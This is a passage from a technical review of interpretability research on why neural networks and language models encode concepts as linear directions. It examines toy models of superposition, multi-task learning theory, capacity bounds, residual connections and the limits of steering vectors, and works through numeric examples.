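| Gemma 4 E2B, word pairs in two languages | Yes | Removing a nonlinearity raised parallelism for all 18 concepts |

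The ResNet experiments are the closest test of the depth law. Networks with two to eight residual blocks learned to classify red and blue cubes and spheres that varied in size, orientation and background colours. Averaged over 20 random seeds, deeper networks ended with higher parallelism in their last layer. Within the eight-block networks, later layers were also more parallel than earlier ones. These results support the theory's prediction that parallelism increases with depth, but additive residual connections could have contributed to the increase. No experiment tested the effect of depth in nonlinear networks without residual connections, so the theory's best evidence on middle layers doesn't distinguish it from the residual explanation.

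The experiments on DINOv3, an image transformer, and Gemma 4, a language model, mainly test the claim about nonlinearities. Yang and colleagues replaced the nonlinearity in one MLP layer with a linear function and measured the residual stream just after it. In Gemma 4, they replaced it only in the last block. Each concept was a translation direction, such as English to Spanish, represented by 80 word pairs. The average parallelism between the word-pair differences rose from 0.207 to 0.242.

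They then fitted probes on half of the word pairs and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3% on average and fell for only one of the 18 concepts, French to Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. Accuracy can be this high despite such low parallelism because a probe fitted on 40 pairs averages out much of what is peculiar to each pair. If all the differences had the same length, the average of 40 of them would have a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one.

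Recordings from macaque monkeys showed a similar trend with depth. Parallelism was about 0.68 higher in a late visual area than in an earlier one for two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs. A brain differs from the model in too many ways for this to be a close test of the law.

### Answering many questions at once

Another argument for linear encoding is based on the information a network needs to answer several questions about the same thing. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a world described by D continuous variables, such as the amounts of food and water in a place. A network receives a series of noisy observations that an unknown nonlinear function has scrambled. It must then answer several yes-or-no questions, each about whether the point given by the variables' true values lies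 on a particular side of a straight boundary.

An optimal classifier gives the correct probability for each answer, and the distance to the boundary can be calculated from that probability. Suppose there are two variables, x₁ and x₂, and the remaining uncertainty in each has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probability that x₁ is positive is 84%, the best estimate of x₁ is one standard deviation above zero, at 0.1. If the probability that 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is positive is 97.7%, the best estimate of that sum is 0.2. The estimate of x₂ must then be 0.175, so the two probabilities are enough to locate the point.

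In general, D questions are enough if their boundaries face in independent directions. Vafidis and colleagues prove that the state of any optimal classifier must then encode the best estimate of all D variables. If the classifier computes its answers by applying a sigmoid to a linear function of its state, the estimate is approximately linear in that state, because the sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the curve that turns distances into probabilities. When the boundaries are random and there are many more questions than variables, the directions for different variables become perpendicular.

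The theorem requires noise in the observations. Without it, the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, which show which side of each boundary a point is on but not how far it is from the boundary. In the experiments, more noise during training led to better generalisation, even though the networks were less accurate on the training questions.

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on recurrent networks, which update one state as each observation arrives. With two variables, they fitted a linear decoder on three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth. The median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was fitted on all four. This is better evidence of a constant direction than ordinary decoding accuracy, because the decoder was tested outside the region it was fitted on. Performance was poor with fewer questions than variables and improved once there were at least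 as many.

The results also held for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry a gated running sum through time, and for one-layer GPT-2 transformers, which have residual connections. Plain recurrent networks have neither kind of additive connection, since they compute each new state afresh, but they succeeded too, so additive connections were not necessary for linear encoding in this task. Transformers did need fewer questions than recurrent networks to generalise well, and they did almost perfectly as soon as the number of questions reached the number of variables.

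Having to answer all the questions at once seems to matter. In another experiment, a recurrent network learned two tasks, with a cue on each trial indicating which one to perform. The network kept a separate one-dimensional memory for each task, and a decoder could not recover both variables from its state.

### How far this reaches for next-token prediction

Neither theory covers a language model directly. The linear laws assume squared error instead of cross-entropy, and two balanced concepts instead of thousands of correlated ones. Yang and colleagues also note that νy may be substantial in next-token prediction, because the target is a token drawn from a distribution rather than a label designed to be clean. They expect parallelism to benefit if the inputs are clean enough to compensate, and conjecture that this is why ReLU-like nonlinearities, which depend more on the inputs, work well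 in language models.

With noisy targets, however, parallelism in the linear model would fall with depth. If νx is 0.04 and νy is 1, a single hidden layer would have a parallelism of 0.67. With three hidden layers, parallelism would be 0.84 in the first and 0.38 in the last. Whatever the two noise ratios are, the law gives a steady rise or a steady fall from the first layer to the last. It can explain why middle layers are partly linear, but not why probes and steering often work better there than at either end.

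Randomly drawn targets are less of a problem for the multi-task theorem. Under cross-entropy, the best prediction is the true probability, and random draws make that probability harder to learn but don't change it. A language model also gives probabilities for many tokens at once, which resembles answering many questions, and Vafidis and colleagues suggest studying next-token prediction in future work. But they prove their result for straight boundaries between continuous variables, and nobody has shown that choices between tokens have that form. The theorem also concerns the state from which the network computes its answers, which in a transformer is the final activation. Like Jiang and colleagues' theorems, it therefore doesn't constrain the middle layers.

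## What do toy models of superposition show about linear encoding?

A hidden layer of a language model has a few thousand dimensions, but text involves far more concepts than that. A layer could still hold them all by superposition, which means storing more concept directions than there are dimensions and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces this arrangement in a very small network. However, that network's step from concepts to activations is linear by construction, so the result doesn't show that training favours directions. That claim needs separate arguments about noise and capacity.

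### Compressing a list and rebuilding it

The network's input x is a list of numbers called features, each standing for the amount of one concept. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then rebuilds it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and h is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' values. The model uses the same columns to reconstruct the features from h. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

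Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term shrinks when the network represents a feature at full length, and the second grows when directions overlap. Overlap never pays in this case, so a linear network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important. The ReLU changes this by turning negative readings into zero. If only one feature is active, directions that point away from it then add nothing to the loss.

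Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU network on five features in two dimensions. With dense inputs, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere replicated many of the basic results.

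*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect of sparsity with two on/off features stored in one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, and the stored value is h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both are active and cancel out. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting zero for the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

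This example also shows that a probe's score can depend on what the probe measures. A linear regression from h can explain only half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains about 95% at p = 0.05. But a linear classifier with a cutoff at h = 0.5 correctly detects whether the first feature is active, except when both features are. A low regression score therefore doesn't rule out that the activations are a sum of directions.

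### Five features on a pentagon

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1, the reading of one feature when another is fully active is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. The table labels the features A to E around the pentagon and gives the readings before the bias and ReLU are applied.

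| Active features | A | B | C | D | E | After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | A reads 0.69, the rest 0 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 | A and B read 1, the rest 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B reads 0.31, the rest 0 |

When only one feature is active, the bias removes false readings for neighbouring features but also lowers the true reading. Trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the reading for a fully active feature returns to 1, but the reading for a feature at half strength is only 0.28.

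The last row shows a serious failure, in which A and C are active but the output contains only B, a false positive. Such failures are rare if the features are sparse. When each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active in about 20% of inputs, and exactly two non-neighbours are active in about 1%.

Neighbours, by contrast, reinforce each other, and the network recovers A and B exactly. This helps explain what happened when Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together. The network placed these features at right angles if it had room and side by side if it didn't, and it tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together. In a larger run with two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular.

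Perpendicular directions in this model therefore indicate that features occur together, while Jiang and colleagues' theory predicts them for unrelated concepts. This is another reason not to infer from perpendicular directions in LLaMA-2 that the model has learned which concepts are unrelated.

### The encoder is linear by assumption

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) "focuses on the assumption that representations are linear". The model's hidden layer is h = Wx, so even before training, each input feature has a direction that is the same for every input, and its parallelism is always 1. Training changes only the lengths of these directions and how they are arranged in the space. The experiment can't show that training favors directions over some other code, because the model has no other code available.

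Another code could also have a lower loss. The paper's appendix gives an example that packs two numbers, x and y, into a single number t. With three levels, the rule is

t = (⌊3x⌋ + y)/3,

where ⌊3x⌋ is 3x rounded down. If x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, then t = (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. To decode t, multiply it by 3 to get 1.8. The fractional part gives y exactly, and the whole part shows that x lies in the middle third of its range, so the best guess is 0.5. If x and y are uniformly distributed, the average squared error is 1/108, compared with 1/12 for storing one of them and guessing the average for the other. The nonlinear code is nine times better. A network can't compute the sudden jumps exactly, but Elhage and colleagues found that a version with steep ramps still beat linear compression.

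They give three reasons for expecting linear representations anyway:

- A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so simple computations naturally produce amounts along a direction.
- A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would need several.
- What a linear map learns about a direction in some contexts carries over to others, so the network needs less data.

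The second reason is essentially the linear-reader account, and none of the three depends on residual connections. All three are plausible, but the toy model doesn't test them. Elhage and colleagues also argue that gradient descent probably has difficulty finding nonlinear codes, because compression and decompression have to match, and that the extra neurons these codes need probably outweigh the benefit of the saved space. They describe part of this reasoning as "just intuition".

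The linear view has passed at least one risky test outside the toy model. When linear probes failed to read the board from the Othello network, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, argued that the network might be using a different set of linear features. Neel Nanda then confirmed this by relabelling the stones. In a comment on the paper, Nanda called this an informally pre-registered prediction. This result is better evidence for linear encoding than the toy model, but the Othello network is a transformer with residual connections, so the result doesn't help identify the cause.

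### Does interference favour linear codes?

Crowding itself may also make linear codes preferable. When many concepts share a space, reading one of them also picks up a little of the others, which acts as noise. A given amount of noise shifts the reading of a linear code by the same amount whatever the concept's value, while in a nonlinear code the shift can depend heavily on that value.

A small amount of noise can cause large decoding errors in the packed code. If noise moves t from 0.6 to 0.68, the decoder multiplies by 3 and gets 2.04. Its estimate of y drops from 0.8 to 0.04, and its estimate of x rises from 0.5 to 0.83. With this simple decoder, the code loses its advantage over storing x alone once the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

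With a realistic number of active concepts, the noise could easily exceed that. If directions are random, k other active concepts of size 1 add noise of about √(k/d) to the reading of a concept in d dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, ten active concepts produce noise of about 0.05, and a hundred produce about 0.16.

Information theory supports the argument only when the noise is high. *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) studies how best to send a signal through a noisy channel with limited power, judged by squared error. If the noise is Gaussian, the best code approaches a linear one as the noise grows, whatever the distribution of the signal. Interference from many concepts should be roughly Gaussian because it is a sum of many small terms. But unless the signal and the noise are both Gaussian, the best code is linear at no more than one noise level. Sparse concepts are far from Gaussian,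 so some nonlinear code should usually do better in a less crowded layer.

For an on/off concept, the question is instead whether the step between its two values is the same in every context, since two values always lie on a line. The earlier scrambled code, which stored royalty and the product of royalty and gender, is a useful test. If Gaussian noise independently flips the sign of each coordinate 5% of the time, a reader using the ordinary code gets gender wrong 5% of the time. With the scrambled code, gender is the product of the two signs, so the reader gets it wrong whenever exactly one sign has flipped, which happens 9.5% of the time. No decoder can do better with the scrambled code if the four words are equally common.

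Interference therefore makes a constant direction a more reliable way to encode gender, provided that later layers use gender. If they used only whether royalty and gender matched, the scrambled code would be more reliable. The argument thus supports directions for the quantities the task requires, whether or not humans have names for them, which fits the objective account well.

The argument also has a gap because it assumes that the other concepts already lie along overlapping directions and that the decoder treats them as noise. A more powerful decoder could identify which concepts are active and subtract their interference.

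### How many dimensions does linear reading need?

Garg and colleagues calculated how much such a decoder would save. They assumed that activations are sums of concept vectors and that at most k of m concepts are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. The decoder must recover every concept's value to within a fixed error. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) relaxes this requirement so that decoding only has to succeed with high probability for any given set of active concepts.

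| Decoder | Must work for | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Every combination | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | Every combination | k² log m are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| Linear | A given combination, with high probability | k log m are enough |

With k active concepts, the number of dimensions d needed to keep interference below a fixed error grows as k² in the worst case, but only in proportion to k for a typical combination of concepts. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the worst case, all k concepts shift a reading the same way, so the total interference is about k/√d. In a typical combination, some concepts raise the reading and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel and the total is only about √(k/d).

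For example, suppose there are a million concepts, ten of them are active, and the allowed error is 0.5. Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to handle every combination. Vompa's bound gives about 1,500 for a 99% chance of success, if there is no other noise. Fewer dimensions might be enough in either case, but current language models already have enough to meet the second figure.

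The lower bound for linear decoding is harder to prove, because a concept's probe vector can differ from the concept's direction. Garg and colleagues put the inner products between all probes and all concept vectors into a table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the table can't exceed the number of dimensions. A low-rank table with a diagonal like this must have sizeable entries off the diagonal, and so must every large enough part of it. A result from graph theory shows that at least one probe therefore responds noticeably to 2k other concepts. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those k concepts together makes that probe's reading fail.

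Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid the lower bound. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates texts with a concept from texts without it, some cutoff on the original reading also separates them. The nonlinear decoders that do avoid the bound search for the smallest set of concept values that would explain the activation. One layer of neurons can't do this, although Vompa points out that a transformer could do a similar search in steps over several layers.

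In both kinds of decoding, m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of storable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays small. But if each concept has a fixed chance of being active, as in the toy model, k grows with m. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of storable concepts is then at most proportional to the number of dimensions.

Capacity alone therefore gives a network no reason to make concepts linearly readable, because linear decoding never needs fewer dimensions than nonlinear decoding and needs many more in the worst case. The bounds do show that linear decoding is feasible for a network that has another reason to use it, such as the linear maps at the start of each layer. Like the toy model, the bounds rest on the assumption that activations are sums of directions. Garg and colleagues leave open how well linear probes could work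 if activations did not have this form.

### Changing the data or the loss

Other toy models show that the geometry depends on choices that Elhage and colleagues made for simplicity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies features with more realistic correlations. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features in these models can help reconstruct one another, and that training with weight decay or a tight bottleneck produces clusters and circles like those in language models. This agrees with the word-vector results on months, where the data's statistics determined the shape. However, the encoder in these models is again linear by definition.

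Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the ReLU and changed the loss. Their network compressed 100 features into two dimensions, and the loss counted only the error on one target feature in each example. The other features could appear at up to a tenth of the target's maximum strength. When only one feature was active, the correct output was the largest for 31 of the 100 features in one run, and for more than 50 when the inputs were sparser. So with some losses, superposition does not require a ReLU.

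Commenters objected that this loss makes the task too easy because it doesn't penalise false positives. The reply conceded that the setting is entirely different from the original linear model. Roe and Goldstein had chosen the loss partly because cross-entropy also uses only the probability of the correct answer. The comparison is imperfect because softmax lowers that probability whenever another token's score rises, so false positives do increase a language model's loss. Their experiment is best read as evidence that the number of stored features depends heavily on the loss.

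Shi and colleagues describe another series of experiments, in which the network has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features rather than just return its input, using only 50 hidden neurons. An early version with a residual connection did better than a network would by handling 50 features and ignoring the rest, which seemed to show that the neurons were computing more functions than there were neurons. Later work traced the advantage to the residual connection and the fixed random embedding, which together had added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When the researchers removed that mixture, the advantage disappeared.

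Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a version without the residual connection. Under squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which gives large errors more weight, the network spread its errors evenly and gave each feature its own pattern across five to seven neurons. Copying one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons made the second feature the top output in every pair they tested.

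This is somewhat better evidence than the original toy model, because the hidden neurons apply a ReLU, so their activations don't have to be sums of fixed directions. But the input to each ReLU is still a weighted sum of the features, and the network has only one hidden layer.

### A model with no residual connection

The original toy model has no residual connection. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and nothing adds the input back. It still learns to store five features in two dimensions, so superposition doesn't require a residual stream. Attributing the crowding of directions in transformers to residual connections would leave the same crowding in this model unexplained.

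The toy model provides much less evidence about why networks encode concepts as directions at all. Its equation, h = Wx, assigns each feature a direction with or without a residual connection. The model also has only one compression step, while the residual account concerns many layers adding to the same sum. It can't test the linear-reader account either, because a linear map reads h in every version of the experiment.

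Elhage and colleagues suggest that nonlinear compression would most likely be worthwhile in the residual stream, where one layer could pack information tightly and a much later layer could unpack it, saving space in between. This is awkward for the residual account, because adding vectors together doesn't rule out such a code. In their view, networks are discouraged from using nonlinear codes by the extra computation needed to unpack them before the next mostly linear step. A network without residual connections would need that extra computation too.

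A direct test would train networks with several nonlinear layers, with and without residual connections, and measure parallelism in the codes they learn for h. Small recurrent networks come closer to this test than the toy model does, and some of them learn nonlinear codes.

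## Does adding each layer's output to a running sum make concepts linear?

The evidence suggests that residual connections give all of a transformer's layers a common set of coordinates, but not that they turn concepts into directions within those coordinates. They are a plausible cause to consider because the theorems about next-token training don't explain why the middle layers encode concepts as directions, and every one of those layers has a residual connection around it.

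### One channel for every layer

In the framework of Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own. If h₀ is a token's embedding and Fⱼ is the function that layer j computes, the activation after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁).

Each layer reads the stream through an input matrix and adds its result through an output matrix.

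Suppose the stream starts at zero, an early layer adds (0, −0.5) because the text suggests a man, and a later layer adds (2, 0) because the text is about royalty. The stream then holds (2, −0.5), the activation from the "Long live the" example. A neuron with input weights (0, 1) receives −0.5 with or without the royalty vector, whether it is one layer further on or thirty. If the layers add the same vectors in every context, the step from male to female is the same for royals and commoners, so parallelism is 1.

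Multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. These act like a direct connection between the two layers, however many others lie in between. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares this arrangement to a simple computer program in which each layer sets some variables and every later layer can use them. The strongest argument for the residual account is that a concept needs to be written only once, and a fixed vector is the easiest form for many later layers to use. But a fixed vector is easiest to use partly because later layers read the stream through linear maps, and those maps may themselves be a cause of concepts being encoded as directions.

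In this framework, a layer can delete a vector from the stream by adding its negative. Space in the stream is limited. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear old information. For example, some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. The framework also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the input.

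### How much of "nearly linear" is architecture?

Beren Millidge (2023) argues more broadly for linearity in *DL models are secretly linear*. Millidge lists 15 kinds of circumstantial evidence, including linear probes, image generators with a direction for "wearing sunglasses", and the erasure of concepts by removing a subspace. In the comments on a forum copy of the post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge clarified that the claim is about the space of internal features, not the map from input to output. Millidge guessed that features are about 90% linear, but called that figure "completely uncalibrated".

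Several items on the list concern weights instead of activations. For instance, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models can produce a working model, but this doesn't show that either model encodes gender as a direction.

Millidge offers six possible explanations for why networks represent concepts linearly, and residual connections aren't among them. Four concern the world's natural concepts, a preference for simple solutions, the demands of generalisation, and how little large networks move from their initial weights. The fifth is that human brains can perceive only linear features, so researchers miss the nonlinear ones. The only architectural explanation is the use of activation functions such as ReLU and GELU, which are close to linear.

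Later measurements suggest that activation functions are not the main cause. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best possible linear map to each MLP layer of three small language models. In GPT-2, these maps explained between 22% and 99.6% of the output's variance, depending on the layer. In the second block, the figure was 95% for GPT-2 but 45% for Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the two models differ in other details, such as how they mark word order, but the activation function alone clearly doesn't determine how linear a layer is.

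Residual connections do explain one well-known result. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map could predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's with a score of about 0.99 out of 1. The score fell markedly when they tried to predict only what each layer had added to the previous activations.

A layer can score 0.99 even if no linear map can predict any of what it adds to its input. If the input has length 1 and the addition has length 0.1, the best linear map copies the input. Its squared error is 0.01 out of a total squared length of 1.01, which gives a score of 0.99. Activations in neighbouring layers are similar mostly because the later one contains the earlier one, so their similarity doesn't show how either encodes a concept.

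### Addition can carry any code

"The residual stream is linear" can mean that a concept has one direction within a layer, that this direction stays the same from layer to layer, or that adding a vector has a predictable effect on later layers. Adding each layer's output to a running sum has different implications for each of these claims.

Adding each layer's output to a running sum has the least effect on whether a concept is encoded as a direction within a layer. Any function G can be written as x + F(x), by setting F(x) = G(x) − x, so a residual block with enough neurons can compute anything that a plain block can. This includes the scrambled code that stores royalty and the product of royalty and gender. Once a layer has added that code to the stream, addition preserves it just as well as it would preserve a constant gender direction.

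Addition helps more when different layers compute different concepts. If one layer adds a fixed vector for gender and another adds one for royalty, each concept has a constant direction in the sum. But this assumes that each layer writes its concept as a fixed vector, which is most of what the residual account has to explain.

### Removing layers from a trained network

The best early evidence that residual connections shape activations across layers came from Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016). *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* reports what happened when they removed layers from trained image classifiers without retraining. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Removing a block from a 110-layer ResNet had no noticeable effect, unless it was one of the few blocks that shrink the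 image, which had a modest effect. With 10 of its 54 blocks removed, the ResNet's error rate was still only about 20%. The error also rose gradually as more blocks were shuffled.

Veit and colleagues explain this by expanding the sum. With two blocks, the output is

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)),

so information can pass through both blocks, either one or neither. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ such paths, and removing one block leaves half of them intact. A plain network has a single path, and removing a layer breaks it.

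Language models also tolerate some layer removal. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. The damage depends heavily on which layer is removed. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium lowered average accuracy by 1.6%, while removing layer 0 lowered it by 18% and destroyed the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. Removing neighbouring layers together can also be much worse than spreading the removals out. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), LLaDA-8B kept 94% of its score on maths problems when eight carefully chosen layers were skipped, but only 40% when the skipped layers could be consecutive.

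These tests are good evidence that layers in a residual network use compatible formats, since a layer can often process activations that would normally go to its neighbour. They aren't evidence that the format consists of concept directions, because removing a layer that didn't use or change the scrambled code would leave that code intact too.

Probes on either side of a residual connection have a similar limitation. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained image classifiers so wide or deep that long runs of layers had almost identical activations. They trained linear probes to predict the image's class from each layer's output before and after the connection added the input back, and concluded that the connections help preserve information through these runs. But the probes measured how well the class could be decoded, not parallelism,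 and similar runs also appeared in wide networks without residual connections.

### Directions drift with depth

If the residual stream carried concept vectors unchanged, each concept would have the same direction in every layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) relies on a version of this idea, stating that directions at different depths are comparable "because the residual stream is additive". In Gemma-3 12B, steering vectors for three kinds of prompt hint had cosine similarities of 0.49–0.82, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41.

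Other measurements show concept directions drifting considerably. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared directions before and after the layers in which each concept takes shape. Across 493 concept-model pairs, the average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Change is most likely in those layers, but directions also drift elsewhere. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), the vectors for mathematical concepts had a cosine of 0.88–0.90 between neighbouring layers, and the similarity decayed over about 10 layers.

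Much of this drift affects all concepts together. The same study fitted one linear map between two layers, using three-quarters of the concepts, and tested it on the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.79–0.91 with the actual ones, compared with 0.58–0.79 when assuming the vectors stayed the same. The pattern of similarities among the concepts barely changed between layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) also found that most of its steering directions rotated with depth while their relations to each other stayed stable.

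If all the activations in a layer rotate together, by 30 degrees for example, the step from "king" to "queen" stays parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". A concept can therefore have a constant direction within each layer even if that direction differs between layers. This weakens the residual account, which explains constant directions by the persistence of vectors from layer to layer, because the vectors persist only in part.

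Residual connections do, however, explain why it makes sense to compare directions across layers. In a plain network, someone could reorder the neurons of one hidden layer and adjust the weights on either side without changing the output, so the cosine between a direction in that layer and one in the next is arbitrary. In a residual stream, the same reordering would have to apply to every layer, which leaves the cosine unchanged. A cosine of 0.9 between directions in neighbouring layers is therefore a real effect of addition. But a low cosine between distant layers may reflect drift in a concept's direction, so it is weak evidence that two vectors represent different concepts.

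### A straight path is not a concept direction

The most direct evidence that residual connections affect geometry comes from *Residual Alignment* by Li and Papyan (2024), named after a pattern they found in trained image classifiers. When they followed one image through the network, its activations were equally spaced along a straight line. To see why, they computed each block's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in the block's output for a small change in its input, and left out the part due to the residual connection. The directions that mattered most to one block also mattered most to other blocks, and their strength at block k was proportional to 1/k.

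These properties together produce the equal spacing. Suppose each block changes only the first coordinate, and block k increases it by a fraction 1/k. If an activation starts at (1, 2), the first block adds 100%, giving (2, 2). The second adds 50%, giving (3, 2), and the third adds 33⅓%, giving (4, 2).

Li and Papyan then trained networks without residual connections, and the alignment between blocks disappeared. They used 8 blocks because networks with 16 failed to train without the connections. Networks with residual connections also showed no alignment before training, so the connections alone were not enough to produce it. The disappearance is partly expected, because the layers of a plain network don't share coordinates, so two of them could do the same thing to the same information and still look unaligned.

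A straight path for one input across layers is different from a concept direction shared by different inputs at the same layer. In the next example, the activations start in the scrambled code, and block k adds 1/k of the current activation.

| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| king | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (3, −3) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | (−3, −3) |
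| man | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−3, 3) |

Words can move through the layers along straight lines in equal steps, as in Residual Alignment, without gender having the same direction for every pair of words. If "queen" minus "king" points up and "woman" minus "man" points down in every layer, the parallelism for gender is always −1. Conversely, if each layer rotated the ordinary royalty-and-gender code by 30 degrees, every word would follow a curve while parallelism stayed at 1.

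The pattern is also much weaker in language models. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied more than 30 of them with a score that equals 1 for a perfectly straight path. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. A path of 32 steps that are all perpendicular to each other would score √32, or about 5.7, so the trained paths are only somewhat straighter than that. Training did align the blocks' Jacobians across layers, and models with more alignment did better on benchmarks. Untrained models with the same residual connections showed no such alignment.

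### What happens to an added vector

John Hewitt's argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, that addition doesn't guarantee a predictable steering effect, is easiest to follow for a single block. The block turns h into h + F(h), and with a steering vector v it turns h + v into h + v + F(h + v). The difference is

v + F(h + v) − F(h).

The residual connection contributes the first v. The rest depends on F, which is nonlinear. For example, a block with one neuron that adds to the second coordinate could have F(h) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)·(0, 1).

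| Activation h | Vector added | Change in F | Total shift in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

At (1, 0), adding the vector has twice the effect of subtracting it, because adding it switches the neuron on and subtracting it leaves the neuron off. Adding it at (0, 0) has half the effect of adding it at (1, 0). If the block were one that clears out old information, such as F(h) = −ReLU(h₂)·(0, 1), adding (0, 1) at (1, 0) would have no effect.

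Hewitt adds that being able to write the stream as a sum doesn't distinguish transformers from other networks. A plain network's activation is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. This successfully answers the claim that a sum of contributions makes steering linear, but residual connections still make a difference. Adding v to the input h of a plain block changes its output by only F(h + v) − F(h). A residual connection also passes on a copy of v, which later layers can build on or cancel.

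In trained models, a layer's own response to a small added vector is large. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobians of whole blocks, including the residual connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the layer's own response relative to the whole Jacobian fell with depth from 0.96 to 0.52. In early layers, this response is therefore generally larger than the copy of the vector that the residual connection carries forward.

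Over many layers, these responses concentrate changes into a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts estimated how many directions carry the effect of a small change at the first layer through to the last. They found about 7 out of 4,096 in Llama. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. The residual connections were the same both times, so training produced most of the concentration.

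Steering can still have a consistent effect on average. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) steered a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at one layer at a time and measured the average shift in the final activation. The shifts from all layers but the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the shift from steering at the last layer. If the residual stream had carried each vector to the end unchanged, the shifts would have been this similar only if the vectors were too. Alternatively, later layers may have turned different vectors into similar shifts, which would make steering predictable for a reason that has little to do with addition.

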